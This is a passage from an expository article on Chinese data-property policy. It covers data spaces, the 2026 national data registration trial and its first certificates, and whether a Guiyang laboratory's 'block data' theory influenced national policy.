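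Gao Fuping (2026), in *数据空间制度论*, discusses how organisations can share data through "data spaces". Each member keeps its data in its own system and publishes a description in a common catalogue. Software called a connector then handles requests and enforces limits on use. Data spaces have much the same aim as block data, but members don't have to surrender control to a central platform, which makes data spaces a better solution when departments and companies refuse to open their data strips. Gao traces the idea to database research in 2005 and to later German and European projects, and bases his Chinese version on the rights of the data holder.

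### Registration begins

In July 2026 the National Data Administration issued trial guidelines for registering data property. Liu Yuanyuan (2026) reported in *数据也可申请全国通用“身份证”了* that the agency's national registration system had begun trial operation by mid-September. Registration is voluntary and covers data resources, products and services. A registrar examines the data's description, its source and the rights the applicant claims, then records them and issues a certificate. The registrar must refuse illegally obtained data.

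The first registrars are the data exchanges in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The Beijing exchange gives public notice of each application and allows objections before it issues a certificate. It also handles transfers, changes, renewals and cancellations. Companies can use the certificates to support a loan, to list data in their accounts or as evidence in a dispute. Shen is one of the experts who explain the system in the report.

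The exchange in Guiyang, the Laboratory's own city, was not on that first list when the national system started, although it had opened in 2015, before most of its rivals. It is unclear whether it has joined since. Its omission is little evidence for or against the Laboratory's theory.

Wu and Liu (2026) report in *56家企业和机构获得我国首批数据产权“身份证”* that 56 companies and institutions had received the first certificates by 21 September. The certificates attest rights to hold, use and operate data, and more than 15 of them concern data for AI. Shenzhen Airlines registered its aircraft maintenance records, which it hopes to turn into a fault-prediction service for other airlines and airports. The retailer JD.com registered a dataset for training robots.

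A data register can't work exactly like a land register. Only one plot occupies a given place, but two companies can independently collect identical weather readings, and under Liu Wenjie's theory both would have a valid right. A certificate is therefore better evidence of where a company got its data than of an exclusive claim to the content.

Wang Liming pointed out that a seller can promise the same "exclusive" licence to two buyers, and registration should help with this. Zhou would expect less from it. He blames the poor results of China's data exchanges on their attempt to sell data separately from the business that produces and uses it, and a certificate doesn't change that. A fair test would compare sales and disputes for registered datasets with those for similar unregistered ones, but fifty-six certificates are too few to settle the disagreement.

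### Resemblance and influence

| Question | The Laboratory's scheme | National policy and registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data? | An owner, who can grant a usufruct to others | Left open; certificates cover holding, use and operation |
| How do personal and property interests relate? | Both belong to data rights | Privacy law protects the person; processors can register property |
| What is the place of sharing? | The essence of the right | A policy aim, with access for those who helped to generate the data |
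| What is the legal basis? | A proposed law on data rights | A policy document and trial guidelines |

The two schemes are most similar in letting one party use and profit from data that another controls. They differ on ownership, which is a large difference for a theory of property.

The timing makes it less likely that the Laboratory was the source of the policy. Zhou notes that in 2016, the year before the Laboratory turned to data rights in *Block Data*, a national plan for information technology called for a system to protect data property. When the Measures came out, the planning agency's website carried an explanation by Xiong Bingwan, a law scholar who took part in the same academic debate. Wang Nian attributes the right of data contributors to the influence of the European Union's Data Act, then a draft. This is a scholar's judgement rather than a statement from the drafters, but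 it is more specific than anything that connects the Measures to the Laboratory.

Local legislation shows no stronger link to the Laboratory's theory. Guizhou's own big data ordinance doesn't cover data ownership, but the province passed it in 2016, before the Laboratory developed its theory, so the omission doesn't count as a rejection. Shenzhen's draft ordinance came closer to the idea. It would have created a "data right" (数据权) that government bodies could hold as well as people and companies, but the final version of 2021 replaced this with protection for "property interests".

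The Laboratory could still have influenced policy privately, for example through Lian's CPPCC seat, because officials don't always credit the ideas they use. A drafting note that cited the Laboratory, or a ministry's reply adopting one of Lian's proposals, would be good evidence of this. No such document has come to light, and the similarities alone don't establish influence.
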